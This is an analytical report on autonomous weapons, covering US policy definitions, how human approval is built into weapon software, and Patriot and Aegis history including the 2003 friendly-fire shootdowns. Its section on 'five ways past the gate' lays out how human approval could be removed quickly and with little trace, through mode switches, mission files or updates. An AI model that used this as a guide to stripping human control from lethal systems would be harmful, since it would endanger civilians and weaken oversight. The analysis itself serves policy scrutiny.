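# Weapons Whose Human Control Is a Software Setting, and How Fast That Control Could Be Abandoned

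## Human control over weapons and the argument about speed

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each one. The US Navy has used one since 1980, the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun with an automatic mode for shooting down missiles (Horowitz, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). Many more weapons now carry some of the technology needed for autonomy. Drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, and Ukrainian forces routinely use software that recognises targets or helps a drone to navigate. In a typical strike, a person still decides whether to attack.

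Keeping that person has two drawbacks. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, and when jamming, terrain or distance cuts it, most drones fall or drift off course. The drone also needs a crew, which CSIS puts at three to six people for a single small drone hitting a single target: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who makes the decision. A drone that needed no approval would not depend on the link and would need fewer people. Armed forces that insist on human approval give up these advantages, and in a hard war they would have reasons to drop the requirement. How quickly they could do so, and whether anyone else would notice in time, depends on exactly what the approval consists of.

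### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the sequence that leads from finding a target to hitting it the kill chain. Divisions of it vary, but six steps are enough here. Take a drone hunting for tanks:

1. Detect: a sensor picks up an object.
2. Track: software follows the object as it moves.
3. Identify: the object turns out to be a tank, and an enemy one.
4. Select: out of everything identified, this tank becomes the target.
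5. Approve: someone consents to the attack.
6. Fire: the drone dives, or releases its weapon.

An engagement is the selection of a target and the use of force against it, so it begins at step 4. Software can do every step except approval, which by definition a person must give. The usual terms for human control describe what happens at the approval step.

With a human in the loop, the software may find, track and identify a tank and propose it as a target, but the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If that person does nothing because they are distracted, overloaded or cut off by jamming, the attack goes ahead, whereas a weapon with a human in the loop would not fire. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or can call it off. Horowitz imagines an air-to-air missile, launched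 where radio does not work, that switches on its seeker, uses a computer-vision algorithm to look for an aircraft and destroys what it finds.

Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on these weapons, would like to drop the loop terms. He thinks they suggest continuous human supervision, which even ordinary guided missiles never had, and obscure the fact that a commander has authorised the use of force and an operator has launched the weapon. He is right that a person decides something in every one of these cases. But the loop terms distinguish the decision to launch, made before the weapon has found its target, from the decision to approve, made afterwards. A software change could remove the later decision.

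### What US policy requires

The United States published the first national policy on autonomous weapons in 2012. The current definitions come from its revision, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which an operator can override, so a weapon with a human on the loop counts as autonomous in American usage.

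A weapon system is semi-autonomous if it "is intended to only engage" a single target or specific group of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may acquire, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the weapon to its target, as long as the operator still decides which targets to attack. A "specific target group" has to be a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than a model of tank.

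These classes match the loop only roughly. A homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its crew uses tactics that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view, even though nobody approves the lock itself. Target groups also complicate the classification. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), an article on the law and policy site Just Security, gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one and still count as semi-autonomous weapons.

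More important for the question of speed, the directive classes a weapon as autonomous by what it *can* do once activated, but as semi-autonomous by what its users *intend* it to do. A drone able to attack alone, but issued to troops on the understanding that they will choose every target, seems to satisfy both definitions. The Department of Defense partly resolves this overlap by counting weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous. But it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously, so whether a weapon needs that review can still depend on intent.

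Just Security reads the first definition more narrowly than its wording, as covering only weapons both "able and authorized" to attack alone. On that reading, a change of orders turns a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, although under the literal wording it was already autonomous. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision left key terms ambiguous, and this definition is a fair example.

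The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander's decision to send a weapon on a mission can count as that judgment. Some autonomous weapons must also pass reviews by senior officials. As Horowitz told reporters when the directive came out, in a briefing that Breaking Defense covered, it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system." It also does not require a human in the loop, and the phrase appears nowhere in it. The only American commitment to a human in the loop that Horowitz cites is for nuclear weapons, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

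Defense officials themselves misunderstand the directive. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told the news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Horowitz says many people in the Pentagon mistakenly believed that the 2012 version prohibited autonomous weapons. Some of the restraint in the American forces may therefore come from belief in a rule that does not exist.

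The directive's wording may also change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. It calls for "controllable" AI systems, meaning ones that can be monitored and corrected, which is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop. The deadline fell in early September, but later that month *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the directive's two rounds of senior review as current.

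### Ability, permission and new software

People who say a weapon "needs" a human operator can mean several things, and how long it would take to do without the operator depends greatly on which they mean.

Some weapons cannot attack without a human operator. A cheap drone that a pilot steers by video has no software for distinguishing a tank from a tractor. If its radio link fails, the attack fails, and a general cannot change that by giving an order.

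Just Security reports that other weapons can operate fully autonomously but "are fielded as semi-autonomous systems by doctrine and policy alone." This unused ability is a latent capability. The main example is a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly fly a whole mission by itself while the operator keeps the final decision. The evidence is thin because it comes largely from Anduril's marketing and a 2023 interview with its chief executive. According to the article, contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

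Other weapons cannot attack on their own today, but they carry the sensors, processors and munitions to do so and lack only the software. Horowitz sketches how the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly beside a piloted one, might gain this ability. At first, the pilot would oversee any use of force. A later generation, with updated autonomy software, might get permission to find and attack enemy bombers by itself.

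If a weapon's ability to operate without human control is latent, removing the human may take only an order and a changed setting. If the ability is missing but the hardware is ready, someone has to write or retrain the software, then test it unless the force chooses to skip that step. According to Wood and Hamilton, small changes to a model's training data can shift its behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret, and proper testing can take longer than producing the next version.

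Switchable autonomy describes weapons that can work with or without human approval, depending on their software or settings. The setting may be outside the weapon. CSIS argues that software that assigns targets to many drones at once should count as an autonomous weapon once it can select and engage targets without an operator. If such software included the approval step, one change to it could affect every drone it commands.

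### The argument

A restraint here means a state's practice of not fighting in a way that it could. Having a person approve each attack is a fairly informal restraint. The UN's *New Agenda for Peace* called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but Just Security reported in July 2026 that the governments involved had not achieved its core goals, partly because they disagree about definitions. Just Security also found no reports of the United States deploying offensive weapons of this kind, and no direct official statement that it does not deploy them.

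The worry about speed can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Many weapons can attack without a person's approval, or could easily gain the ability.
2. What holds them back is a setting in their software or a rule about their use.
3. Their owners can change that setting quickly, on many weapons at once, and unseen.
4. States that abandoned earlier restraints needed long and visible preparation, such as building new weapons, filling stockpiles or writing new doctrine.

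*Conclusion:* if states began to drop human approval, others would have little warning before the restraint collapsed.

Warning time is the time between the first sign that outsiders read correctly and the first use. It is negative if the sign comes after the use. Premises 1 to 3 are enough to support the conclusion. Premise 4 adds the comparison with the past. If it were false, the warning would be just as short, but there would be less reason to call the situation new. Premise 3 combines three claims, and some could be true even if others were false. For example, a slow change made in secret may give no warning, even though a fast change that everyone can see still gives a little.

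The dispute over Premise 1 is mostly about where the weapon has to fight. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, grants that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. He denies that they can replace people in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt, hiding or planting a bomb. He thinks more data and computing power will not help, because machines lack the necessary judgment. As a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated the same thing, and two Rangers were wounded. His story shows how hard the problem is, but it is little evidence that a machine would have done worse. Horowitz, who wants more autonomy, ranks the environments in much the same order. He considers ships and aircraft the easier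 targets, individual people far harder, and an autonomous tank among the hardest things to build, but he allows that large advances in AI could change this.

Accounts of what armies have already fielded also conflict. CSIS says that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a weapon that takes a goal and works out everything else on board, and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest. Later in the same paper, it says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The two statements are hard to reconcile unless CSIS is using a different standard in each. Requiring a weapon to plan a route, navigate without GPS and choose how to strike is a much higher standard than the directive's, which is that it select and engage targets. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that hunts radar emitters, arguably met the directive's standard in the early 1990s. The number of weapons that satisfy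 premise 1 depends heavily on which standard one uses.

The trouble with premise 2 is that a rule may exist for a technical reason. Just Security says that only policy holds some weapons back, but adds that these policies often stem from remaining technical limits, such as hacking, surprises in the environment and attacks on the wrong target. If an army requires an operator because the weapon makes too many mistakes without one, lifting the rule means accepting those mistakes, which the army might do in a desperate war.

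Speed is the best-supported part of premise 3. Wood and Hamilton note that Ukraine has adapted drones, software, jamming equipment and doctrine within days, though they add that the United States and other NATO countries generally cannot. Their evidence is about adaptation of every kind, and none of it addresses the removal of human approval in particular or whether outsiders would see the change. Premise 3 also says that many weapons could change at once. CSIS puts the number of drone types in Ukrainian service at around 400, and in the United States each manufacturer ships its own control software, so a single update would not reach all of these drones.

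Premise 4 is a historical claim, and it is weakest in cases where the forbidden act needed no new weapon. For example, a navy whose submarines spare merchant ships can start attacking them just by giving an order.

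## How human approval is built into a weapon's software

The approval gate is the point where a weapon's software has an attack ready and waits for a person's consent. Premise 2 of the argument about speed treats this restraint as a setting or a rule. Whether it is only a setting depends on how the designers built the gate and how much work the operator does there.

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) describes a "deterministic checkpoint", where a "control entity", which may be an operator or another piece of software, allows or stops the weapon's planned action. Deterministic software always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can verify the checkpoint even if the weapon's target recognition is unpredictable. The checkpoint first tests the plan against fixed limits, such as how long an action may last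 and where it may happen. In semi-autonomous mode, it then sends the plan and the test result to the operator for a go or no-go decision. In other modes, the software can skip that step and authorise the plan on the test result alone.

The same guide recommends care with "flexible autonomy", the ability to turn autonomous behaviours on or off after a system enters service, without reprogramming it. The Department of Defense says it wants this ability so that commanders can grant more autonomy as they gain confidence in a system, revoke it quickly when they lose confidence, and respond to changes in policy or the rules of engagement. For firing, the guide asks for consent from a human, or from the control entity under criteria that an operator set or verified beforehand. This is at least stricter than the guide's 2007 predecessor. In slides from 2015, Demmick complained that the older guidance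 let autonomous systems take over any function and did nothing to ensure a human in the loop at any level.

A British armed forces minister has said that there "must be a human in the loop" and also that it must be possible to "take the human out of the loop when required." Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, quotes the minister in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) and calls this a contradiction. It may be one in principle, but software could be designed to meet both requirements, and flexible autonomy would roughly do so.

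### The Army's turret

In 2019 Bruce Jette, the US Army's acquisition chief and a former tank officer, explained why an engineer might build a weapon first and add the human approval step afterwards. At an event that May he described an experimental tank turret that would hunt for targets and shoot them once he switched it on. *Top US Army official* (Field, 2019) quotes a video in which he told the audience, "Notice I didn't say 'then it asks to fire.'" *Can the Army perfect an AI strategy* (Army Times, 2019) reported that he went through the steps again in October. The turret would tell a Volkswagen from a Russian-made troop carrier, work out which vehicles were threats, rank them, calculate the shots and fire.

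Jette's reason was practical. Each step in the chain uses the results of the one before, so if different teams build target recognition, ranking and fire control as separate products, somebody has to make them fit together later. He expected "1,000 interface problems" from that. In May he said it was "easier to put in breakpoints", which interrupt a chain that already runs from end to end, than to join up "piecemeal functions". In October he said he would add an interface afterwards for "any safety concerns we want."

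If engineers add the approval step last, the weapon can already operate without it. Removing the step later requires no new capability, and the developers will have run the system without it, if only in a laboratory, to measure its speed.

The Army's actual turret was less complete than the one Jette described. It used ATLAS, a programme to find and identify targets for the guns of ground vehicles. In June 2019 Breaking Defense reported that ATLAS would have no physical connection to the trigger, so a person would have to fire. Jette told the site that his engineers would work on speed first, but would add the safety features and human controls before they connected the system to a weapon, even for a test without ammunition. By October 2020 the design had changed. When a reporter for Breaking Defense (2020) tapped a target on a touchscreen, the turret swung its 50mm cannon onto it and chose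 the ammunition. He could not fire, but only because the Army had not enabled one more button. Software to rank the targets was still planned for a later upgrade, so the operator chose what to shoot first as well as approving the shot.

An operator who only approves or rejects a finished proposal is easy to remove, because every other step still happens. If the operator also recognises or ranks the targets, the force has to replace that work with new software or accept worse shooting. Jette wanted the first arrangement. He told Breaking Defense that the soldier would not aim or control the fire but would confirm "you want the shot taken." His remarks concern one experimental turret and do not show how many manufacturers build weapons this way, although the latent capabilities that Just Security describes are what one would expect if many did.

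The public argument over ATLAS was about how little can be learned from the system's architecture about the restraint on its use. The Army's first notice to industry, in early 2019, asked for technology to "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least 3X faster" than crews could manage by hand. After alarmed headlines, the Army added a paragraph, reprinted in Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?*, that placed the work under Directive 3000.09. An official told Defense One, in *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019), that the Army was not putting a machine "in a position to kill anybody." Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019) pointed out that the Army had changed the wording but not the programme. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns for a ban, told the site that stated intentions differ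 from real ones.

### Permissions that change in flight

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, writes in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that every autonomous weapon has a permission state, the set of actions its software may carry out at a given moment without new human input. This describes weapons that have to cope with jamming better than a gate that is either open or shut. Navigating, transmitting, tracking, proposing a target and attacking it can each have their own conditions, such as a working sensor, a recent position fix or a connection to the operator.

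Oktenli gives the example of a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack, inside an area where a commander has approved engagements. Its radio link drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys confuse its sensors. The software withdraws permission to attack but lets the munition keep flying and watching. Then the link briefly returns, or a target track steadies for a few seconds. If the software restores permissions as readily as it withdraws them, one good reading may be enough to let the munition attack again. If readings hover around a threshold, permission may switch on and off repeatedly, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". An enemy could exploit this by jamming in pulses. Oktenli proposes withdrawing permissions immediately but restoring them slowly.

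So one weapon can move between categories of human control during a single flight without anyone changing a setting. When its permissions are widest, the munition in the example needs no approval for each target. After they narrow, it may need an operator's approval again. The weapon is following rules that people wrote before launch, so this shift does not mean that anyone has abandoned a restraint. The restraint changes when someone rewrites the rules, and a small edit can be enough. Suppose a weapon needs its operator's approval whenever its software rates its confidence in a target below 95 percent. Lowering that threshold to 70 percent would remove the operator from many attacks, though the software would still require approval below 70 percent.

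### Five ways past the gate

Five kinds of change let a weapon attack without human approval. The times below are estimates of how long each change takes to make, excluding the testing and training that a careful force would add.

| Change | Who can make it | Time (estimate) | How far it spreads | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting another mode | Operator or commander | Seconds to minutes | One weapon, or all those under one controller | An entry in a log |
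| New mission or configuration file | Commander or planning staff | Minutes to hours | Every weapon that loads the file | The file, and a record of its author if the force keeps one |
| Update to the code | Developer, usually with the force's consent | Hours to days if the code is ready, weeks to months if not | Every weapon that runs the software | Version numbers, code history, test reports |
| Added computer and recognition software | Manufacturer or military workshop | Weeks to months for a fleet | One weapon at a time, as parts arrive | Orders, deliveries, parts in wreckage |
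| Pre-set behaviour when the link fails | Designer or planner, before launch | Seconds after the link drops | Every weapon with that behaviour that loses its link | The earlier setting, and perhaps nothing from the attack |

Selecting a mode is the quickest way to remove human approval because the software for firing with and without it has already been written. On American warships with the Aegis air-defence system, a person normally presses the button to fire, but Breaking Defense notes that the crew can also set the computer to launch interceptors by itself. The setting can also have intermediate levels. Brian Sadler of the Army Research Laboratory told the Army Times that he wanted a "risk knob" that commanders could turn from minimum to maximum. Some functions can switch safely only as a group, which limits how fast the mode can change. The Department of Defense asks designers to rule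 out hazardous combinations of modes and make every change of mode verifiable. This means the operator can confirm the change, but people outside the force would not see it.

Carey's article proposes that commanders divide a map of the battlefield into cells and give each one a maximum level of autonomy for a limited time. A drone might attack without human approval over empty enemy ground but need it near a hospital. The boundaries and times would be loaded in the mission file before launch, so the drone could change its behaviour without a radio link. Carey intends this to keep commanders responsible, and every boundary would record who set it and when it expires. But redrawing the map would also be an efficient way to drop approval across a whole front, because it would change every drone that loaded the new version. Drones already in the air without a link would keep the old version,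 so for them the change would take at least until the next launch.

Software updates take longer to prepare than a change of mode, but they can affect more weapons. The US Air Force now owns a common architecture that separates the software that flies a mission from the aircraft that carries it. In April 2026 Northrop Grumman's test aircraft, Talon IQ, passed control between three companies' autonomy software during a three-hour flight, according to Gerald Mako in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026). The flight demonstrated switching between finished packages, and Mako does not report that any of them removed human approval. But it suggests that once a package without the approval step existed, a force with a common architecture could load it on several types of aircraft. Updates also leave more records than a change of mode, because programmers, testers and officials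 all handle them, but Mako warns that rapid over-the-air updates make it hard to keep those records current.

Of the five, only adding a module can give a weapon an ability its hardware did not support before. ATLAS is an example because its parts came from separate projects. Breaking Defense reported that the recognition software, the fire control and the gun did not depend on one another, and that the Army could have put them on different vehicles or connected more sensors. Such modularity makes adding a module easier, but Jette's worry about interfaces fully applies, and someone has to buy, deliver and fit the hardware for each weapon.

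Behaviour after a lost link is unusual because enemy jamming can trigger it. The designer or planner chooses beforehand whether the weapon returns, waits, continues to a target or looks for a new one. An earlier version of Directive 3000.09, quoted in TechSpot's *US Army addresses controversial killer robot program*, barred weapons that lost contact from picking new targets themselves. Continuing to a target that the operator has already chosen is much less controversial. Carey writes that in Ukraine the operator's role often ends at lock-on, hundreds of metres before impact, and software finishes the attack. Drones that work without a constant live link have become fairly common there, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

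The same journal reports a test in which Ukrainian drones had authority to select and kill targets without human oversight. The claim comes from a drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. To an observer, such a drone might look much like one finishing an attack that its operator had approved. The link is by definition down at the time, so the drone sends back no data, and if it explodes on its target, it destroys any log it carried.

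### Approval in name only

All five kinds of change alter something in the weapon. Human control can also weaken while every setting stays as it was.

A weapon whose operator approves every proposal within a second still has a human in the loop, but the approval is nominal if the operator never looks at the evidence. Carey calls this "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature." Psychologists call the underlying habit automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer proposes. Breaking Defense raised the danger that an ATLAS gunner would press fire as thoughtlessly as a phone user accepts new terms and conditions. More time does not necessarily prevent this. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes commanders who have ninety seconds to act on recommendations from AI systems that they did not build and cannot fully audit.

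Speed by itself is a poor sign of nominal approval. An operator who has watched a tank for ten minutes may sensibly approve the strike in a second, while a bored one can let a minute pass without thinking. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision, with waivers for commanders. The proposal is weakened because the rule would guarantee operators time to think but not ensure that they use it. The refusal rate would be more informative, although a low rate could also mean that the software rarely proposes a bad target.

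Nominal approval still differs from no approval, because the weapon depends on its link and its crew, and an operator who becomes suspicious can stop the attacks by withholding approval. But this approval no longer provides a check on individual targets. A force in that position could remove the approval requirement without much change in what it hits, and its commanders might see little reason to keep paying for operators.

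When one approval covers several targets, human control depends on what the person approved. Jette described a system that proposes five targets and an order for shooting them. A soldier confirms the list, and the gun engages only those five. Jette called this "on the loop", but by this report's terms it has a human in the loop, because the weapon cannot fire until the soldier consents. Control holds as long as the targets stay what they were when the soldier looked. It weakens a little with each shot, since the crew of the fifth vehicle may have climbed out with their hands up before the gun reaches it.

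Drones running software from the company Swarmer coordinate among themselves which one attacks first and when, but a person decides on the use of force, according to *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. "You set the target and they do the rest," said an officer in a unit that has used the software over 100 times.

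A commander can approve an area instead of a single target, for example by clearing drones to attack any tank inside a certain square for the next hour. The commander has then approved a description, and the software selects the targets that fit it. Jette also considered letting an officer look at drone video and clear a platoon of robots to fire on a whole group. Russell objected that in such a case "the algorithm is making the target recognition and firing decisions." He is right if the officer approves a kind of target, but less clearly right if the officer has seen each vehicle in the group. With approval by area, no human decides on each engagement, even though someone approved the area and the records will contain a signature. Oktenli adds in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) that if the design never required a human decision, investigators cannot find one later.

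An approved area can grow without any change of mode. The current directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with its commander's intentions, or to stop or ask the operator again. Scharre (2023), who helped write the original policy, concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits in time and space, but the passage he discusses ties those limits to the commander's intentions and sets no maximum. A series of ordinary orders could expand an approval from one square kilometre for ten minutes to a whole district for a week. There is also pressure to expand approvals. In January 2019 remarks collected by George Washington University, Jette said of defence against artillery shells that there were "not enough men to put in the loop" to approve every shot.

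A veto that expires makes attack the default: the software announces an attack and carries it out after, say, ten seconds unless the operator objects. This puts the human on the loop from the start, so replacing approval with such a veto is a real change to the weapon even if the screen looks nearly the same. The operator can then gradually lose control without any further change, because the ten seconds available to consider one proposed attack become half a second each when twenty are proposed at once. Carey reports that operators in Ukraine already face more engagements than they can meaningfully review, and that Ukraine plans to have fewer people supervising more aircraft.

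## Weapons that already have both modes

Some weapons already in service can attack with or without a person's approval, so they can be used to test premises 1 and 2. The main public survey of them, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), is old. It catalogued weapons with autonomous functions for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, using open sources that include manufacturers' publicity. Most of the weapons it found that can attack without approval are defences against missiles and other projectiles. Armed forces have accepted autonomy in these defences for decades, but that is weak evidence that they would accept it in a weapon that seeks out and attacks people or vehicles.

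| Weapon | What it attacks | Modes | What holds the autonomous mode back | Who selects the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Missiles and, at sea, fast boats | Probably human on the loop as standard | Very little once the gun is on | Ship's commander |
| Aegis | Aircraft and missiles | Operator fires, or automatic | Navy practice, which keeps it for self-defence against cruise missiles | Ship's commander and crew |
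| Patriot | Aircraft and missiles | Semi-automatic or automatic | Doctrine, which differs by target | Battery crew, under orders |
| Super aEgis II | People | Human in, on or out of the loop | The buyer's configuration and a password, according to the maker | The buyer |
| Dual-Mode Brimstone | Armoured vehicles | Radar search or laser guidance | The crew's judgement about who else is in the area | Probably the launching crew |
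| Harop, Harpy NG, Orbiter 1K | Radars, vehicles and other targets | Autonomous or guided | Users seem to keep it for radars | Unclear |
| Bullfrog | Drones, possibly ground targets | Accounts conflict | An operator's order, according to the maker | Unclear |

### Defences against missiles

Engineers at Bell Laboratories and MIT built the first automatic air-defence system during the Second World War, and the principle has hardly changed since. A radar finds an object, and a computer works out from its path and speed whether it is a threat. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the Phalanx gun's computer checks whether the object is approaching and whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and it ignores anything outside a speed range that the crew can adjust. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that crews normally run the gun with a human on the loop, because it is a ship's last defence. The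 land version fires only at incoming projectiles, while the naval one can also fire at boats, a difference they attribute to the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong thing.

Some defences have no mode that waits for human approval. Active protection systems, which shoot down rockets and missiles before they hit a tank, have to react in a fraction of a second. One that takes 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is fired from at least 400 metres away. All 17 models in the SIPRI survey carry out the whole engagement alone, although the crew can switch them off. These are autonomous weapons, but they don't add to the worry about how fast human control could be abandoned, because they have no approval step to remove.

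Aegis has both modes, and the US Navy keeps the fully automatic one for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. Its worst known mistake happened when people made the decision to fire. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The computer correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian signal, but the crew, under stress, took it for a fighter diving to attack. The Washington think tank CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) suggests that better automation might have prevented this. A navy might therefore want less human involvement to improve accuracy as well as speed.

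The Army's Patriot is the best-documented weapon with both modes. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, describes them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can abort a missile in flight. The U.S. Army lists separate automatic and manual settings for identification, so a crew can automate either identification or firing and keep control of the other.

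Patriot had an automatic mode from the start largely because the software already existed. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the control logic came from Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where little else resembles a missile. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among airliners and friendly jets, and Hawley's early research suggested that the software was too "brittle" (unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations) for those conditions. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode, but the mode stayed in the software.

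That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because semi-automatic mode was too slow. By 1997 the U.S. Army field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* told units defending against ballistic missiles to "fight in the automatic TBM [tactical ballistic missile] engagement mode." The manual explains that the operator has very little time to decide once the system has classified a target as a TBM.

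This history supports premise 2 better than any other documented case. Crews had an automatic mode that only doctrine kept them from using, until the Army changed the doctrine and told them to use it. The support is limited because the rule was not the only thing that changed. Upgrades from 1988 onwards had given Patriot its ability to hit ballistic missiles. The original rule also had a technical reason, which still applied to aircraft. Hawley says that after 1991 the Army trusted the automatic mode more than its record justified, while reducing crews' training and experience.

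### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence role, but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very rare mistake was likely to happen at least once. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

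The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the aircraft had just begun its descent when a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, probably because of a power failure that the Tornado's crew could not see. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the target as its path changed.

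On this account, people launched the missile, so the weapon had a human in the loop, but most of the errors came before the launch. The computer used very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, based on those from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The battery also lacked one set of codes for identifying friendly aircraft. The crew had a minute to act, which was too short to work out that the software was wrong, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They followed their rules of engagement, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that American investigators found no negligence.

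In the reports on this case, "autonomous" means that the battery was largely cut off from its headquarters, not that the weapon fired by itself. The British summary lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, and FlightGlobal wrote that missing equipment had restricted the battery to "autonomous mode". The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

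After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley reports that they had batteries keep the system in automatic mode but drop their launchers to standby, so the software could carry out every step of an engagement except the launch. This in effect added an approval step without changing the software. Whether the system could fire now depended on both its mode and the launchers' readiness, and the officer giving orders had to remember both settings.

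On 2 April this arrangement failed. In Hawley's account, it happened as follows:

1. Radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's control centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for a possible engagement.
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or had forgotten.
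4. The first launcher to become ready fired.
5. Near the expected target, the interceptor switched on its own seeker. There was no ballistic missile to find, but there was a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit it.

The official version is different. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) covers a summary released by US Central Command, which ran the war. According to the summary, one battery mistook the jet for a missile, and the control centre accepted the identification. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The reports reinforced each other, and the control centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

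If Central Command is right, people ordered the attack out of misplaced confidence, but if Hawley is right, nobody meant to fire and one order about readiness removed the last human check. Later events give Hawley's version some support. He says that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for *failing to stop* the engagement, which would be an odd charge against an officer who had deliberately ordered it, though Central Command told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley also led the Army's later work on keeping Patriot crews alert. But he published his account 14 years after the event, and the two versions may describe the same order, since an order to make the launchers ready had the effect of an order to launch and could look like one.

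FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* stated that a battery "still needs permission from the tactical control officer before engaging," reflecting the expectation at the time that a human would be in the loop. In automatic mode, as Hawley explains it, the battery has permission to engage by default.

The clearest official figure for time is the one minute the crew had in the Tornado incident. Hawley does not say how much time passed between the order on 2 April and the launch, but by his account no one made another decision in between, so the delay was the time a launcher needed to become ready and fire. Anyone who noticed the mistake would have had to stop the engagement within that time or abort the missile in flight.

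Changing the restraint across the force took longer than that but was still quick. Commanders introduced the standby rule within the ten days or so between the two shootdowns. After the second, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, took away their authority to fire even in self-defence. *Fact*, an article in The National Interest, says commanders also barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes. Both changes added human control, and neither needed new equipment. Relaxing the rules again would presumably have been just as quick. The tighter rule also had a drawback, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get the Air Force's permission. Hawley says the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat, and that it was lucky there were no more missiles to shoot down.

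CNAS describes Patriot and Aegis as systems that "can revert quickly to human control", especially when friendly aircraft are nearby. The switching may well be quick, but in Hawley's account of the F/A-18, the problem was that the officer was mistaken about which state the weapon was in, not how fast it could switch. Hawley also calls the automatic mode "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", with few points where an operator can influence what it does.

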